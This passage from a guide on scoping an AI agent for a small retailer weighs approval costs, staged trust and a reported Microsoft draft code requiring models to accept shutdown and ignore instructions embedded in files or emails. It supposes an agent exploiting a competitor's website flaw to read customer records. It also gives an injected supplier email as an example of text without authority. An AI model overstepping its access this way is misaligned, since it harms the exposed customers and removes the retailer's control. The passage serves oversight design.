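A serious objection to this caution is that an AI agent may be better than the retailer at setting prices and choosing stock, and a narrow scope wastes that ability. Constant requests for approval also train people to click "yes", so the requests may cause delays without protecting the retailer.

The earlier figures support the complaint about approvals. If the retailer's time is worth $60 an hour, a $15 question takes 15 minutes, and 400 questions would take 100 hours a week. A retailer with five hours can give each question 45 seconds. If such a quick look catches almost nothing, the shop loses $300 of time and nearly $1,600 from mistakes, which is worse than never asking. In the same five hours, the retailer could examine the 20 largest decisions properly, for a total cost of $1,060.

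ESMOR's prison had the same weakness on a larger scale. Immigration officials worked in the building, but their presence wasn't enough to supervise the company. Hart and colleagues report that the company told its guards not to share information with the officials, and that the immigration service didn't do all it could to enforce the contract.

This is a reason for the AI agent to ask for approval less often, but not a reason to give it more access, since withholding access takes none of the retailer's time once it is done. Too many approvals may even mean that the agent has more access than it needs.

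The complaint about wasted ability is partly right, because a better AI agent should ask less. If its error rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, the threshold for asking rises from $750 to $3,000, so the asking rule widens the scope as the agent improves. Withholding an asset also costs money. If an AI agent could earn the shop an extra $500 a week by ordering stock, a retailer that keeps the supplier login to itself gives up that money, and may be paying too much to avoid a few bad orders.

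A retailer can give an AI agent a narrow scope at first and widen it as results come in. If the agent proposes orders and the retailer checks them, about 150 in a row without a mistake would be good evidence that the error rate is below 2%, because an agent with a 2% error rate would manage that only about 5% of the time. The retailer could then let the agent place orders of that kind without checking them first. But 150 good small orders are weak evidence about large ones, and no number of good orders shows how the agent would handle customers' messages, so the retailer needs a separate record for each kind of decision.

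### Failing a task instead of working around a limit

An AI agent may be able to finish its task only by exceeding its scope. The instruction to finish then conflicts with the limit, and something has to settle which comes first.

Microsoft proposed a code of conduct for its own MAI family of models on 14 September 2026. The draft runs to 37 pages and aims to keep people in meaningful control (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Under the draft, a model should fail its task rather than meaningfully violate the code (Hennis, 2026, *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*). The code takes priority, followed by the policies of whoever builds on the model, and then the user's preferences.

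Several clauses match steps in setting a scope. A model working on its own must have an agreed stopping condition, and once that is met it may not continue or restart without new authorisation. A model with access to a computer system should have only the minimum privileges. It must not hide records of its actions from human auditors, or resist anyone who interrupts it or shuts it down. Text from files, websites and other AI systems carries no authority by default, so an email from the wholesaler saying "order 300 units now" would not count as an instruction from the retailer.

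Microsoft was not yet using the draft to train models, and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027. The draft covers MAI models but not the other companies' models that Microsoft hosts, so a retailer would need to know which model is behind a product. The word "meaningfully" is also vague, so the model has to judge in the middle of a task whether a violation is serious enough to stop. Hennis recommends treating the code as evidence of what the supplier intends, not as a control. He adds that a model which refuses to finish a job may be working as designed, so staff should know this beforehand. For the retailer, that means saying in advance that an honest report of failure is acceptable.

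A published rule also has no effect if the AI agent doesn't follow it. Suppose the retailer's agent, while preparing advertisements, finds a security flaw in a competitor's website and uses it to read the competitor's customer records.

The retailer never granted access to those records, so a list of what the agent may use would not have shown the danger. A written scope is only an instruction unless another system enforces it. The retailer can run the agent on a machine that connects only to the advertising service and the shop. This setup blocks every other site, including those the retailer never thought of. It still relies on the machine's security, and the agent should not have the password for changing the list of permitted sites.

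The "stop and report" plan should cover such incidents too. A report that reaches only the provider, or only the deployer, doesn't help the people whose data was exposed. The retailer should decide beforehand who else needs to be told and how soon, and should ask the provider to promise the same.

### Signs of a badly set scope

A scope that seemed sensible at the start can stop fitting the work. Some signs that the retailer should look at it again are:

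- Nobody can say who would decide if the AI agent met a situation that its instructions don't cover.
- The retailer approves every request, usually within seconds.
- The AI agent never asks anything, even about unusual decisions.
- It keeps running into the same limit, so either the limit is wrong or the task needs something the retailer hasn't provided.
- It has access that it hasn't used for a month.
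- Sales are rising, but so are returns, complaints or the number of people who unsubscribe.
- The only account of what the AI agent did comes from the AI agent.
- The work has no end date or other condition for stopping.
- Someone raises the budget whenever it runs out, without asking what the money bought.
- The retailer couldn't shut the AI agent out tonight without also stopping the shop.
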